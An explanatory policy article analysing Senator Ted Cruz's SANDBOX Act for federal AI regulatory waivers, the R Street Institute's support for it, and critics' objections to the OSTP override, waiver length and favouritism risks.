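# R Street Institute's support for Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act

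## What the SANDBOX Act would do

The *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750) is a U.S. Senate bill that would let companies using artificial intelligence apply to the White House for temporary relief from federal regulations. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on 10 September 2025, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, backed it. Much of the dispute between the bill's supporters and critics is about what it would allow, and much of that can be resolved by reading the text.

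A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets firms try a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and official supervision. *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the Senate Commerce Committee's press release for the launch, traces American sandboxes to a 2016 British programme for financial technology. It counts more than fifty countries with sandboxes for financial services and notes that Utah opened one to every industry in 2021. Cruz's version would sit in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and regulates no industry. Its Director would receive requests about the rules of nearly every federal agency.

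The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" where companies and researchers could test AI tools quickly. Under that plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable the sandboxes, and participants would commit to sharing data and results openly. Cruz's bill would instead put OSTP in charge. Participants would report to the OSTP Director, and the bill does not require anyone to publish test results.

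Cruz released the bill together with a five-pillar outline for federal AI legislation, the Cruz framework. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* describes the pillars. The first, on innovation and growth, covers the sandbox, faster infrastructure permits and opening federal datasets for training AI models. The second concerns free speech and government censorship, at home and abroad. The third targets state AI laws, probably through preemption (federal law displacing state law), and foreign regulation of American firms. The fourth covers impersonation scams and AI-generated sexual images of children, and the fifth covers bioethics and opposition to "AI-driven eugenics." The R Street Institute noted in its commentary backing the package, *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, that the framework is not a formal bill. Cruz planned a series of bills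 to fill it in, according to MeriTalk's *Sen Cruz Unveils First AI Bill in 5 Pillar Framework*, but on launch day only the sandbox had legislative text, and that bill, S. 2750, preempts no state law.

### One application, from filing to agreement

The Director would have a year from enactment to set up the programme, and would have to take public comment on the criteria for judging risk before publishing the final version.

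A company's application must name one or more "covered provisions". The term means a federal agency rule together with its guidance, bulletins and published answers to common questions. It includes rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, but not the statutes containing those orders.

The applicant must fall under federal jurisdiction and must have a US business, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing its agreement. It must describe any criminal convictions of its own, its directors or its senior managers. For each rule, it must explain why it needs relief, what risks it can reasonably foresee, how it would reduce them, and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The bill joins the possible benefits with "or", so an applicant needs to cite only one: gains for consumers, new jobs, wider economic opportunity, progress in AI, or simply more efficient operations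 at its own business.

The definitions of risk are tighter, and they matter because the agency's balancing test names only three kinds:

- A "health and safety risk" is one likely to cause bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health, and the definition includes life before birth.
- A "risk of economic damage" is narrower than it sounds. It means likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A delivery robot that dents a parked car fits. Automated advice that costs a family its savings does not obviously fit, since nothing physical has happened to the assets.
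- Unfair or deceptive trade practices take their meaning from Federal Trade Commission law. This category could catch some of the purely financial losses that the definition of economic damage leaves out.

An agency may record other foreseeable risks when it writes up its decision, but the test itself sets the benefits against these three.

OSTP has 14 days to send a completed application to each agency that enforces or implements the rule. The agency then has 90 days to approve or deny it, and may request one 30-day extension. During the review, the agency must seek input from the private sector and technical experts. The bill does not separately require consumer input or public comment on individual applications. If a request involves several agencies, each decides the part that concerns its own rules, and the Director approves the parts that the agencies have granted.

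A denial takes more paperwork than an approval because the agency must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request or fix the rest. If the agency would approve a safer version, it recommends changes. The applicant then has 60 days to revise the request, and a second review lasts at most 60 days. If an agency misses its deadline at this stage, the Director "shall presume" that it does not object and may go ahead.

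A company whose application is denied can appeal to the Director by answering the agency's concerns and describing how it would reduce the risks. The Director has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" those concerns. If it does, the Director approves the application despite the agency's refusal. Critics object to letting OSTP override the agency. In *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Kraus (2026) concludes that OSTP would have the final say.

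The bill leaves some questions open when the Director overrides an agency on appeal. Even after an override, a waiver takes effect only when the applicant has a written agreement with both the Director and the head of the agency, and the bill has no clause on what happens if the agency head declines to sign. It is also unclear whether a court could review the override. The bill lists four acts that count as "final agency action", the usual gateway to a lawsuit: the agency's record of its decision, the grant of a renewal, the Director's failure to provide an agreement, and a revocation. The Director's ruling on appeal is not clearly among them, so a lawsuit over an override might begin with a dispute about whether the court can hear it.

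The agreement names each rule at issue and sets the terms for reducing the risks listed in the agency's record. The Director has 45 days from approval to provide it. Under the statutory deadlines, an application could take up to 149 days from filing to agreement without the extension or an appeal. With both, the maximum is 239 days, plus the time the company spends writing the appeal.

### How long a waiver lasts

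The first term is two years. Hendrix and Lennett (2025) reported on launch day, in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, that the company may then request up to four two-year renewals, for a total of up to ten years. The Director "shall grant" a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed since the original grant, or the company is breaking its agreement and cannot fix the breach. The agency whose rule is at stake has no vote. In his hearing statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* reprints, Cruz mentioned only two years, which is accurate for the first term. A company that keeps to its agreement could count on ten years if nothing material changes.

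This ten-year limit applies to each waiver. Some commentators confuse it with the bill's sunset clause, which ends the whole programme 12 years after the Director establishes it. Because of the sunset clause, only a company whose waiver starts in the programme's first two years could use the full ten years. The bill has no clause on waivers still running when the programme ends.

The Director may revoke a waiver early only if the company breaches the agreement and fails to correct the breach within 30 days, or longer if the Director allows. Harm to consumers is not in itself a ground for revocation. Whether the Director can revoke a waiver that harms consumers therefore depends largely on what the agency and OSTP write into the agreement at the start.

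### Waivers for everyone, and the special message

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Director may also apply to waive or modify a covered provision without waiting for a company to do so, if the Director believes this would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. The application goes to the responsible agency on the same timetable as a company's. If the agency refuses, the Director writes a statement answering its concerns and then rules on whether that statement is adequate. Kraus described this as OSTP being able to appeal a rejection and then decide its own appeal.

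A waiver that the Director applies for is also broader than an ordinary one, which relieves only one company of a rule. The Director publishes the waiver in the Federal Register, and any person may then apply to use it by signing an agreement and meeting any standard requirements OSTP sets. If enough companies signed agreements, the waiver could in practice suspend the rule for a whole line of business.

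The bill also sets up a process through which temporary waivers could lead to permanent rule changes. Each year, by the first day after 1 May on which both chambers are in session, the Director must send Congress a "special message" recommending rules to repeal or amend because companies have operated safely without them. The message must include how often the Director and agencies have waived or refused to waive each rule, with a summary of the reasons. It must also list any covered provision that the Director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason", a looser standard than the safety rationale earlier in the text.

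Any member of Congress could then introduce a joint resolution to repeal or amend some or all of the rules in the message. A committee that had not reported the resolution within ten legislative days would lose control of it, and Congress would have 60 legislative days from receiving the message to finish. The existing fast-track law, the Congressional Review Act, lets Congress overturn recent rules. Kraus notes that the SANDBOX Act's procedure would also cover older rules and would let Congress change a rule's wording instead of repealing it entirely.

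Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate in practice, because a minority can filibuster by refusing to let debate end. The SANDBOX Act makes the motion to take up one of these resolutions non-debatable, so a simple majority could bring it to the floor. The bill limits debate on the resolution itself to two hours in the House but sets no limit in the Senate, so on a literal reading senators could still filibuster the resolution. Kraus reads the whole procedure as requiring only majority votes, with "no filibusters", and that looks like the bill's aim.

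### What a waiver leaves in force

While a waiver is in effect and the company keeps to its agreement, the government may not bring a criminal or civil action against it to enforce the rule named in the waiver. The agency may not fine the company or suspend its licence for violating that rule. The company must still follow federal statutes, state law and every regulation the waiver does not name. The bill's only provisions on the states require the Director to coordinate with state sandboxes and accept joint applications.

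Cruz told the hearing that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that people using AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". That is correct for statutes but not quite right for regulations, because the programme is meant to excuse participants from rules that their competitors must obey.

Consumers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages (compensation for a loss they can prove) or for an equitable remedy, typically a court order to do or stop something. The clause preserving these rights does not mention punitive damages or the fixed sums that some statutes award without proof of loss. The bill also leaves unclear whether a suspended rule still sets a standard that consumers can enforce in court. That makes little difference if the right to sue rests on a statute or ordinary negligence law, but it would be open to dispute if the right rests on the regulation alone.

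Participating companies must also notify the Director and the relevant agencies within 72 hours of any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice. The 72 hours start when the incident occurs, even if the company discovers it later, which makes the deadline strict for harms that surface slowly. Before offering the product to consumers, the company must disclose on a public website that it is taking part, that it can still face civil suits and, where applicable, that the product is being tested and may not work as intended. The page must also tell consumers where they can complain. The company reports to the Director near the start of the waiver, around its midpoint and before it expires, and the Director reports to Congress every year on who received waivers and what harm followed. Companies may keep trade secrets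 out of their public disclosures.

### An example: reasons for refusing credit

In October 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the bill, complained to OSTP about a rule of this kind (Richards, 2025). It said that lenders' duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit limits the use of complex AI models whose outputs are hard to interpret. It asked for an "explainability safe harbor", which would let lenders use such models subject to their own internal governance. Kraus cites this request when listing the regulations that companies might try to have waived.

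Suppose a lender has a model that predicts defaults well, but the lender can't use it to explain why a particular applicant was turned down. The lender applies for relief from the notification section of Regulation B, the rule on equal credit opportunity. The application goes to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and perhaps also to another federal agency that supervises the lender.

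Whether a waiver could change a duty depends on where the duty is written. Congress wrote some duties into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (U.S. Code, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*). Others appear only in the CFPB's regulation, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, or in its official commentary on that regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*.

| Duty on the lender | Where it sits | Effect of a waiver |
|---|---|---|
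| Not to discriminate by race, sex, age and other listed traits | Statute, U.S. Code | None |
| To tell the applicant the decision within 30 days | Statute, U.S. Code | None, unless the CFPB uses its statutory power to set a longer time for a class of credit |
| To give specific reasons for a refusal, at once or on request | Statute, U.S. Code | None |
| To give the principal reasons, and not just cite a failed score or internal policy | Regulation, CFPB | Could lift it |
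| To include a set anti-discrimination notice and the name of the supervising agency | Regulation, CFPB | Could lift it |
| To give reasons that match the factors the system actually scored | Commentary, CFPB | Could lift it |

The bill's definitions would limit which harms the CFPB could weigh in reviewing the request. The likely harm is that people who are refused a loan cannot find out why, and so cannot correct a mistake in their records or improve their chances next time. That is neither bodily injury nor physical damage to property, so the CFPB could count it in the balancing test only by treating it as an unfair or deceptive practice.

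If the lender gets its waiver anyway, it might tell a rejected applicant that the application "did not reach our qualifying score". Regulation B expressly prohibits that answer, but the CFPB could not penalise the lender for violating that provision during the waiver. The statute would still require specific reasons, and a score alone is hardly specific. The lender would be relying on a court to read the statute more loosely than the CFPB does, and the applicant would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages. If the model can't produce reasons, the lender still could not lawfully rely on it alone.

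So the waiver would remove the clearest federal statement of what a good explanation looks like, but not the duty to explain, which Richards attributed to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rather than Regulation B. The special message could not remove that duty either, because the fast-track resolution can repeal or amend only covered provisions. For that, lenders would need Congress to amend the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through ordinary legislation.

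## Why R Street supports the bill

The R Street Institute's stated mission is to promote "free markets and limited, effective government". Adam Thierer, a senior fellow, writes much of its work on AI policy.

The R Street Institute supported the SANDBOX Act in a commentary on its website. It probably published the piece within days of the bill's introduction, because it refers to the launch of 10 September 2025 as "Wednesday's hearing". It calls the bill "important" and the wider Cruz framework a "constructive blueprint" for Congress.

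R Street is not among the 25 names on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, which include Meta, Microsoft, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Carnegie Mellon University. Its absence is weak evidence of any reservation, since a think tank can praise a bill without joining the sponsor's list. R Street objected to nothing in Cruz's bill, though it does voice reservations when it has them. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, its mostly warm review of the July 2025 plan, objected to provisions meant to keep language models free of ideological bias.

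### Rules written before AI

R Street thinks existing regulations are a "somewhat forgotten element" of the AI policy debate, which has mostly been about new rules. Many existing regulations already cover algorithmic products or could in the future, and a company with a new product in healthcare, transport or finance may run into a rule that an agency wrote for a different technology.

Agencies seldom fix such rules, a habit the World Economic Forum called "regulate-and-forget". The R Street Institute cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. R Street argues that as rules pile up, they raise prices and discourage new companies, and that a system too complex to follow can even reduce safety. A waiver would let a company try its product despite these rules.

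The first step of this argument is sound, though R Street names no rule in its commentary that blocks an AI product. Other groups have, and Kraus cites two of them in Lawfare. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, urged the Federal Reserve to keep generative AI outside its 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed to transport regulations that assume a human operator and so could slow the introduction of autonomous cars, drones and ships.

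The Deloitte figures are weak evidence that outdated rules hold back AI companies. They measure how often agencies amend rules, and a rule that nobody has amended may be obsolete or may still work, as a limit on a poison often does. The survey also covered federal regulations in general, including many with no bearing on AI, so the 68 percent doesn't indicate how many rules obstruct AI companies. The count probably also leaves out some obstacles, such as the 2011 banking document, which is guidance rather than a regulation.

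The bill does not depend on that percentage, though. A company must name the rule it wants relief from, so the applications would show which rules get in the way. This seems a better argument for a sandbox than the Deloitte survey, although R Street doesn't make it.

This argument has a weakness, because companies would also apply for relief from rules that work as intended. For example, Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. That hampers opaque models because the requirement exists to stop lenders from giving useless answers. Fifty applications for relief from one rule would show that companies find it burdensome, but the agency, and OSTP on appeal, would still have to judge whether it is out of date.

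### Trial and error

R Street argues that trial and error can improve public policy just as it improves markets. It cites Phil Weiser, who wrote about administrative law before he became attorney general of Colorado. Weiser criticized a "lack of imagination as to how agencies should operate" and called for "entrepreneurial administration", in which agencies would try new regulatory strategies and legislators would watch them in practice before deciding whether to "embrace, revise, reject, or merely tolerate them". R Street considers Cruz's bill a good example of this approach.

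The SANDBOX Act only partly addresses Weiser's complaint, which, in the words R Street quotes, is about agencies. An agency that wanted to experiment could use the programme to do so. But OSTP could also override an agency's refusals or propose waivers of its own, and an agency that the White House overrules is not acting entrepreneurially.

Nabil (2025), a free-market critic of the bill, also sees a sandbox as an experiment. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, he argues that the core purpose of an AI sandbox is to let agencies observe how new products interact with their rules and then write better ones. He thinks the bill risks missing that purpose because it focuses too narrowly on job creation and centralises the programme. Companies would report to the OSTP Director, although the agency would still be responsible for writing the next version of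 the rule.

The bill does better on the other half of Weiser's idea, which concerns legislators. Congress would receive yearly reports on the waivers, and the special message would direct its attention to particular rules, though these could include rules that no company had tested.

The comparison with markets is also imperfect. A company that makes a bad bet in a market usually loses its own money, which gives it a reason to stop, but in the sandbox customers may be harmed first and then have to sue. The bill provides much more for running trials than for acting on errors. Harm alone is not a ground for revoking a waiver. It might count as a material change of circumstances, which would block a renewal, but no clause defines it as one.

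### Keeping ahead of China

R Street presents its case for the bill as part of a contest with China. It quotes a March 2025 speech in which Cruz called Chinese dominance of AI "a profoundly bad outcome for America and the rest of the world", and it endorses his proposal to repeat the American internet policy of the 1990s. In this account, the American industry flourished under light regulation, while Europe required approval in advance and fell behind.

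In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) reported government figures showing that the digital economy made up 10 percent of US output in 2022 and supplied 8.9 million jobs. In September he told a House hearing that 18 of the 25 largest AI companies are headquartered in the United States and only two in Europe, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*.

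Those numbers establish an American lead, but a comparison of two continents can't show how much of it is due to regulation. The United States also has deeper venture capital markets and a large single market in one language.

Even if regulation was the cause, the lesson would still be mostly about new rules. In his April filing, Thierer praises Congress for not trying to solve every hypothetical problem before companies could go online. The two laws he offers as models, on internet taxes and private spaceflight, both restrained officials from adding burdens to a young industry. A waiver programme is different because a company in the sandbox tries its product only after the government agrees. Thierer contrasts an American "try-first" approach with a European "regulate-first" one, and the sandbox falls somewhere between the two.

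Kraus argues in Lawfare that many of Cruz's public arguments for the bill, including the one about China, would support deregulating AI by any method. The same is true of R Street's arguments. Someone who fully accepts the China argument could reasonably prefer that agencies just repeal bad rules.

### The states

The R Street Institute also says a national framework that overrides conflicting state rules is essential, especially for small companies that cannot afford to comply with all of them. It counts more than 1,000 AI bills introduced across the country in the first half of 2025, a quarter of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois.

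A count of bills introduced exaggerates the burden, since a bill costs a company little until it becomes law. Still, the worry has some basis. In another commentary that autumn, the R Street Institute noted that California's governor had signed dozens of AI laws in two years, and that they affected companies far outside the state.

None of this supports the SANDBOX Act in particular, since the bill does not change state law. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) noted on launch day that the technology industry had sought a ban on state regulation. If state rules do as much damage as R Street believes, a federal waiver is worth less, because it lifts only federal rules.

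### What the commentary leaves out

In its commentary, R Street says that OSTP would "coordinate with federal agencies" on two-year waivers, which could be extended. It does not mention that extensions could bring the total to ten years, that OSTP could override an agency on appeal, that an agency would be presumed to have no objection if it missed the deadline for a second review, or that there would be a fast-track vote on repealing rules.

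Reporters and critics quickly picked up several of these points. On the day of the launch, Whitford (2025) put the ten years in the headline, *US Senator Cruz proposes up to 10 years of regulatory insulation*. The same day, Insurance Journal reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to the override. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* quoted the group's warning that the bill would "automatically grant waivers" when an agency did not act. The warning overstates a presumption that applies only to second reviews, but it at least alerts readers that an agency's inaction has consequences.

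The override is the most important omission for R Street because it is hard to reconcile with the institute's own views about government. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from March 2026, R Street agreed with the administration that AI policy should work through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise". The override would let a White House office with no regulatory experience reverse those bodies' decisions. In R Street's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI*, from November 2026, R Street fellow Nicholas Thielman criticised federal bans on foreign-made communications equipment and called the power behind them an "underappreciated, but costly, source of executive discretion". He favoured a bill that would make the regulator explain itself to Congress.

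The SANDBOX Act would let the Director excuse one company from a rule that binds its rivals. That is a valuable favour, and an organisation that wants limited government would normally address it, even though R Street could fairly answer that discretion to lift a burden is less dangerous than discretion to impose one, and that the bill also requires reports to Congress.

R Street's omission of the fast-track vote is odder, since mentioning it would have helped R Street's case. A waiver temporarily exempts some companies from an old rule, but only repeal or amendment addresses the complaint that nobody revises old rules. Another supporter, the Abundance Institute, praised the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* because it "creates real pathways for permanent reforms".

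### R Street's other proposals in 2025

Five months before Cruz introduced his bill, R Street was promoting a different way to learn about AI. In the April filing, addressed to a House working group on data privacy, Thierer said Congress should ideally preempt state and local rules that obstruct interstate AI commerce. If Congress could not agree on the scope of preemption, it should pass a "learning period moratorium", a temporary stop on certain new federal, state and local AI regulations. The pause would give smaller companies and open-source developers room to grow, and policymakers time to find out which problems needed rules.

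Existing law would stay in force during the pause. Thierer answered concerns about harm by arguing that sectoral rules and existing legal remedies would cover whatever went wrong. That makes R Street's support for the SANDBOX Act a little awkward, because the bill offers a way to waive some of those rules.

The two positions don't flatly contradict each other. The April filing also called for Congress to examine how existing regulations hold back progress. Most of the remedies it lists, such as civil rights law, the law on deceptive practices and ordinary lawsuits, rest on statutes or court decisions that a waiver can't override. But if Congress adopts both ideas, a company could have no new AI rule to follow and a ten-year waiver of the old one, and the protection Thierer promised would shrink to what statutes and courts provide.

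On 18 September 2025, eight days after the launch, Thierer testified about preemption before a House Judiciary subcommittee. In his written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he asked Congress to override state rules on the most advanced AI models, along with state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. He quoted three Democratic governors who shared his worry about a patchwork of laws. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body in the Commerce Department, to oversee the safety of advanced models and coordinate with the states. He also said that some existing federal policies may need reform. He mentioned sandboxes only as something for states to try in sectors they already regulate, and the body of the statement does not mention Cruz's bill.

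R Street had an even better opportunity to bring up the sandbox that autumn, when OSTP asked the public which federal regulations were hindering AI. OSTP would run the sandbox, which is supposed to identify such regulations. R Street submitted long comments on energy, automated vehicles, cybersecurity and copyright, but did not mention the sandbox. It asked agencies and Congress to change the rules directly.

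Federal vehicle safety standards are R Street's clearest example of rules that have fallen behind the technology. They require equipment designed for human drivers, such as steering wheels, brake pedals and mirrors, so a robotaxi without it cannot get certified. Manufacturers can ask for exemptions, but the law caps these at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. R Street wants a cap of at least 100,000, longer exemptions and a firm six-month deadline for decisions. It also wants standards that test how safely the vehicle drives instead of prescribing its parts.

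The SANDBOX Act could not raise that cap, because Congress set it by statute (49 U.S.C. 30113). A manufacturer might instead seek a waiver of the equipment standards, which are agency rules. But federal statute also forbids the sale of new vehicles that do not meet the standards, so it is unclear how much a waiver would help. Automated vehicles already have a temporary exemption programme, but R Street objects that it is too small to allow "meaningful commercial deployment" and ultimately wants a better rule.

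The sandbox also couldn't address much of the rest of the list. R Street calls copyright law "perhaps the most significant impediment to AI development", citing more than 50 lawsuits and possible liability in the trillions of dollars. Copyright depends on statute and how courts apply it, so no waiver could settle those suits. On energy, R Street reports that new power plants typically wait up to five years for permission to connect to the grid, with more than 2,600 gigawatts of capacity in the queue. Waiving a rule might move one company forward, but shortening the queue would require new procedures from the federal energy regulator, which R Street asks for.

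The sandbox fits some of the smaller items better. Federal trucking regulations limit how many hours a driver may work and forbid driving while tired, and neither rule makes much sense for software. A company running driverless trucks could name those rules in an application, and the agency might learn something from a two-year trial about how to replace them. R Street still asked for a separate legal framework for automated driving.

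### R Street's position in 2026

R Street's work on federal legislation in 2026 focused mainly on preemption. In January, Thierer signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). The other signers included the technology trade group NetChoice and others that had also endorsed Cruz's package.

The White House published an outline for AI legislation in March. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework to Govern AI* (2026) reported that Thierer said the outline reflected the president's "try-first" approach and contrasted it with a "regulate-first" bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The R Street Institute called the outline a better starting point than Blackburn's 291 pages of mandates and liability provisions. It also said states could keep many of their AI policies while the federal government oversaw advanced models and the companies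 that build them. R Street's commentary does not mention Cruz or his sandbox.

By June, R Street opposed one version of preemption. Press reports suggested that the White House might offer technology companies some relief from state AI laws if they backed a package of online safety bills. In R Street's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow called this a bad deal. They objected that the safety bills would violate free speech and privacy, and they feared "Swiss cheese" preemption that would leave existing state rules in place and add new federal ones.

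R Street also spent part of the year opposing much heavier federal intervention. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) attacks Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public wealth fund that would give the government significant control over AI. R Street's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks his bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

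There is no sign that R Street changed its mind about the SANDBOX Act, but the bill played little part in these arguments. After the November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, Thierer predicted in R Street's review of the results that the new Congress would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected it to prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and he expected states to keep adding their own rules for chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots.

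## What critics object to and how supporters answer

Some opponents want Congress to reject the SANDBOX Act outright because they see it as plain deregulation. On the day Cruz introduced it, J.B. Branch warned in Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* that companies could get "hall passes" from rules that protect the public. The Tech Oversight Project's *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called the bill a "sweetheart deal". On 9 December 2025 the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) sent congressional leaders a letter with 81 signatories, including itself, the United Steelworkers, National Nurses United and the Center for Democracy & Technology. In September 2026 Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner called the bill "an unprecedented mechanism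 for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

Other critics like sandboxes but think Cruz designed this one badly. Nabil (2025) offers the most detailed redesign in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, a National Taxpayers Union Foundation brief, and faults the bill for neglecting what regulators could learn. In a covering letter to Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, Nabil commended Cruz for advancing the discussion. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, was more favorable. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed a "serious proposal" but wanted lawmakers to think about the sandbox's limits and refine the bill (MacKenzie, *Sen. Cruz Introduces AI Sandbox Legislation*).

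### Who decides

Both camps object to letting OSTP override an agency. The Tech Oversight Project points out that this would include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces children's privacy rules. Nabil objects that OSTP has neither the enforcement powers nor the specialist knowledge of the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Department of Transportation.

The bill partly addresses this objection. The agency reviews the application first, and to approve an appeal, the Director must explain in writing how the applicant has dealt with the agency's concerns. But the applicant can offer new precautions on appeal, and the bill gives the agency no right to comment on them before the Director rules. The agency's remaining leverage is that its head must sign the agreement.

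Supporters have said little in defence of the override. In *WTAS* ("what they are saying"), the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, the Abundance Institute comes closest by praising the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators". Supporters could argue more fully that officials take the blame when a product they allowed hurts someone, but rarely when they keep a useful one off the market, so they will refuse too often unless somebody can overrule them.

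That is a good argument for having an appeal, but a weaker one for sending it to OSTP. The four purposes the bill gives the programme all concern developing AI or the jobs and economic opportunities that come with it. An official charged with those purposes would decide whether the FDA had been too cautious in protecting patients.

Nabil would have regulators run separate sandboxes for their own sectors. The FDA could oversee one for medical devices, while several agencies would share one for finance. But a company whose product falls under several sectors would lose the single application that Cruz's bill offers. It seems better for OSTP to keep coordinating applications without the power to overrule the regulators.

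Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project also say that waivers would be automatic if an agency failed to act within 90 days. They are right about the deadline, because the Director must presume that an agency does not object if it misses the 90-day limit for its first review. The bill has no such presumption for the 60-day review of a revised application. Even with the presumption, a waiver would not be automatic, because the U.S. Senate text says the Director "may proceed", and the waiver still requires a signed agreement.

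The deadline could still matter a great deal. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, notes in The American Prospect that the bill does not limit how many applications a company can file or how many rules it can name in each. Companies could therefore send an understaffed agency more requests than it can read. The agency may ask for 30 more days, but the bill does not require the Director to agree.

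### Breadth and length

Several critics describe the bill as broader than it is. It does not let anyone waive a statute, but the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards says it could arguably apply to "any law or regulation", and the Tech Oversight Project says "any law or rule". Gyauch-Lewis suggests waivers of two statutes, one exempting the turbines that power the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI from the Clean Air Act, and the other exempting an employer from the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

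The examples are stronger if they refer to regulations rather than the statutes that authorize them. A company could ask for relief from Environmental Protection Agency rules issued under the Clean Air Act, or from privacy rules issued under the federal health insurance law, which Gyauch-Lewis also mentions. Congress often leaves the details to agencies, so waiving a rule can matter even when the statute still applies.

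People on both sides also get state law wrong. The bill would not block states from regulating AI, as AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* says, or help avoid a patchwork of state laws, as Alliance for the Future, a supporter, says. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*, a supportive commentary from a libertarian think tank, correctly explains that state laws on deepfakes and Nevada's restrictions on AI in mental health care would stay in force. Companies might argue otherwise in court, as Branch predicted in The American Prospect, but the bill disclaims any effect on law outside the waiver.

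The programme would still be very broad. It would cover any product, business model or production method that uses AI even "in part", which Branch thinks could include "almost anything that has a computer component to it". Meta saw this breadth as a virtue because a wide range of businesses could benefit, "not just a select few". A sensible argument for Meta's view is that legislators cannot predict which old rules will obstruct a new technology, and any list they wrote would go out of date.

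Nabil answers that agencies should grant waivers only where a rule materially impedes testing or deployment. Cruz's bill requires applicants to say why they need a waiver but sets no such threshold. Adding one would leave every sector eligible while excluding companies that merely find a rule expensive.

The maximum length is harder to defend. Nabil cites the legal scholar Hilary Allen's finding that most financial sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years. He proposes one to two years for AI, with a few months' leeway. He says Cruz's bill allows up to twelve years, but it allows ten. MacKenzie describes the renewals as eight years long, but a company would have to request each two-year renewal separately.

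Supporters could reply that under a two-year limit, a company whose product works well would have to withdraw it or break the law if the agency had not yet revised the rule. Investors who foresaw this might never fund the product. That justifies some renewals, but not making renewal the default, as the bill does. Renewal could instead depend on evidence that the product is safe and that the agency needs more time to write a better rule.

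### Favouritism

In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, makes the most serious version of the charge that the White House would favour its friends. He argues that lobbying the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules, tends to win relief for whole industries, whereas waivers reward individual firms and so invite individual bargains. He points to the temporary tariff exemption that Pfizer received after agreeing to charge state Medicaid programmes less for some drugs. He suggests that a company might one day give to a presidential library and expect a waiver in return.

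Goodwin acknowledges that waivers are not new. Congress has for decades let agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration grant them. In those programmes, the agency head decides, and the public can find out about requests and comment on them. Alvarez and Conner's word "unprecedented" therefore fits the White House's role better than it fits the idea of waiving rules.

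Nabil shares Goodwin's worry, though their politics are quite different. He says the bill has no clear eligibility requirements or selection criteria. He overstates the point about eligibility, because applicants must fall under federal jurisdiction and have, or plan, a US business. But he is right that the bill doesn't specify which projects officials should prefer. The criteria that OSTP must publish concern risk, and a favoured company and its rival could both meet them.

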